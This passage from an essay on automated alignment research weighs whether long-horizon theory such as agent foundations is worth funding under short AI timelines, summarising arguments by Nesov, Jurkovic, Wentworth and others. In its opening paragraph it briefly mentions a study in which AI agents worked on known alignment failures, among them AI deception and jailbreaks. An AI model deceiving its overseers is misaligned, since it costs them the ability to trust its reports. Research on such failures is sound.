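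So far, automated alignment research has succeeded on crisp, easily scored tasks. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) set AI agents to work on ten known failures, with 28 human safety researchers for comparison. Anthropic chose failures with existing benchmarks, such as tests for deception and jailbreaks, partly because an objective score protects against the errors Bowkis and colleagues describe. The paper acknowledges that the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. It also didn't test whether the fixes would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

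Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, likewise thinks running experiments is the most obvious fit for today's AI. He classes designing the benchmarks as conceptual work, which depends more on judgement. If he is right, AI may shorten projects that were already short before it shortens long ones by much.

Resolution accepts much of this. It says that the hardest part of mathematics may be choosing good definitions, that its theories will be so simplified that even a formal proof will leave some doubt, and that automation may not work in time. But these difficulties may be a reason to fund human theorists now. The Hong Kong team's contribution was to state a hard problem in a form that AI could work on. RESI, a new institute whose founders include cryptographers, wants to do something similar for AI safety. Cryptographers turned vague ideas into precise definitions,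 often revising them along the way, and built methods that satisfied them. If theorists can do that for even part of alignment, AI will have more well-defined problems to solve. The theorists might also fail, or define something that doesn't matter.

### Starting work that AI may finish

Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argued that a theory can be worth starting even if people have no hope of finishing it. Future AI researchers will need directions, and a half-finished agenda would guide them better than none. He thinks this applies especially to agent foundations, since interpretability may have uses sooner.

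Charbel-Raphaël, a critic of interpretability, replied that short timelines probably cut the usefulness of such work by a factor of ten. A tenfold reduction for a seven-year project relative to a two-year one implies about a 37 percent chance each year that time runs out. He pointed out that time spent on deep theory can't go to monitoring existing models or to policy, and that a mistaken theory could send future AI researchers in the wrong direction. He also suspected that theorists liked Nesov's argument because it justified what they were already doing. That may well be true of some of them, but it doesn't affect whether the argument is right.

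David Manheim took Nesov's side. He thinks superintelligence could still be a long way off even if an early form of general AI arrives soon, and that people neglect valuable research by treating their most likely scenario as certain. An older post, *If no near-term alignment strategy, research should aim for the long-term*, argues that if nothing can reduce the risk soon, only long-term research could help, however unlikely it is to be ready in time. Its author doesn't believe the premise and recommends funding a variety of projects.

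Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, is more pessimistic than any of them. In a debate with Irving (gustaf 2026, *Transcript*), he said he expected current human institutions to be unable to align superintelligence. Irving strongly disagreed. If Yudkowsky is right, Resolution's fallback of publicising the obstacles it finds is probably the most useful part of its plan.

In the most practical reply to Nesov, Nikola Jurkovic argued that an AI company's agents will pursue a line of research only if the company's leaders, or the agents they trust, think it's worth the computing power. He concluded that people doing long-term research should now concentrate on credibility and on "having a widely agreed-on theory of change", or their work will probably be wasted. On this view, a theory of change matters more for long-term research when time is short, because someone else will have to decide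 whether to continue the work.

Wentworth disagreed. He expected at least one company to keep selling access to models nearly as good as its best, so outside researchers could use them on their own agendas without persuading anybody. Lucas Teixeira replied that companies would keep most of their computing power for their own research, and Thane Ruthenis thought they might stop selling their best models once these became too dangerous or too valuable. Resolution's plans are more consistent with these worries than with Wentworth's optimism. It expects to need strong security before companies will share some of their most advanced models, and gives this as a reason for building one large organisation.

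Jurkovic also advised researchers to postpone work that needs a lot of engineering until AI makes engineering cheap. ARIA reached a similar conclusion when it cancelled the machine-learning part of Safeguarded AI. In a seven-year project, for example, a funder could pay for the definitions and early theorems now and leave the software until year three or four.

Unfinished work can help a future AI only if researchers write it down and share it. The researcher who proved the first of the learning-theory results in 2021 kept them private for five years because the main conjecture was still open. A funder of long projects could ask its researchers to publish partial results every year, along with the definitions that didn't work.
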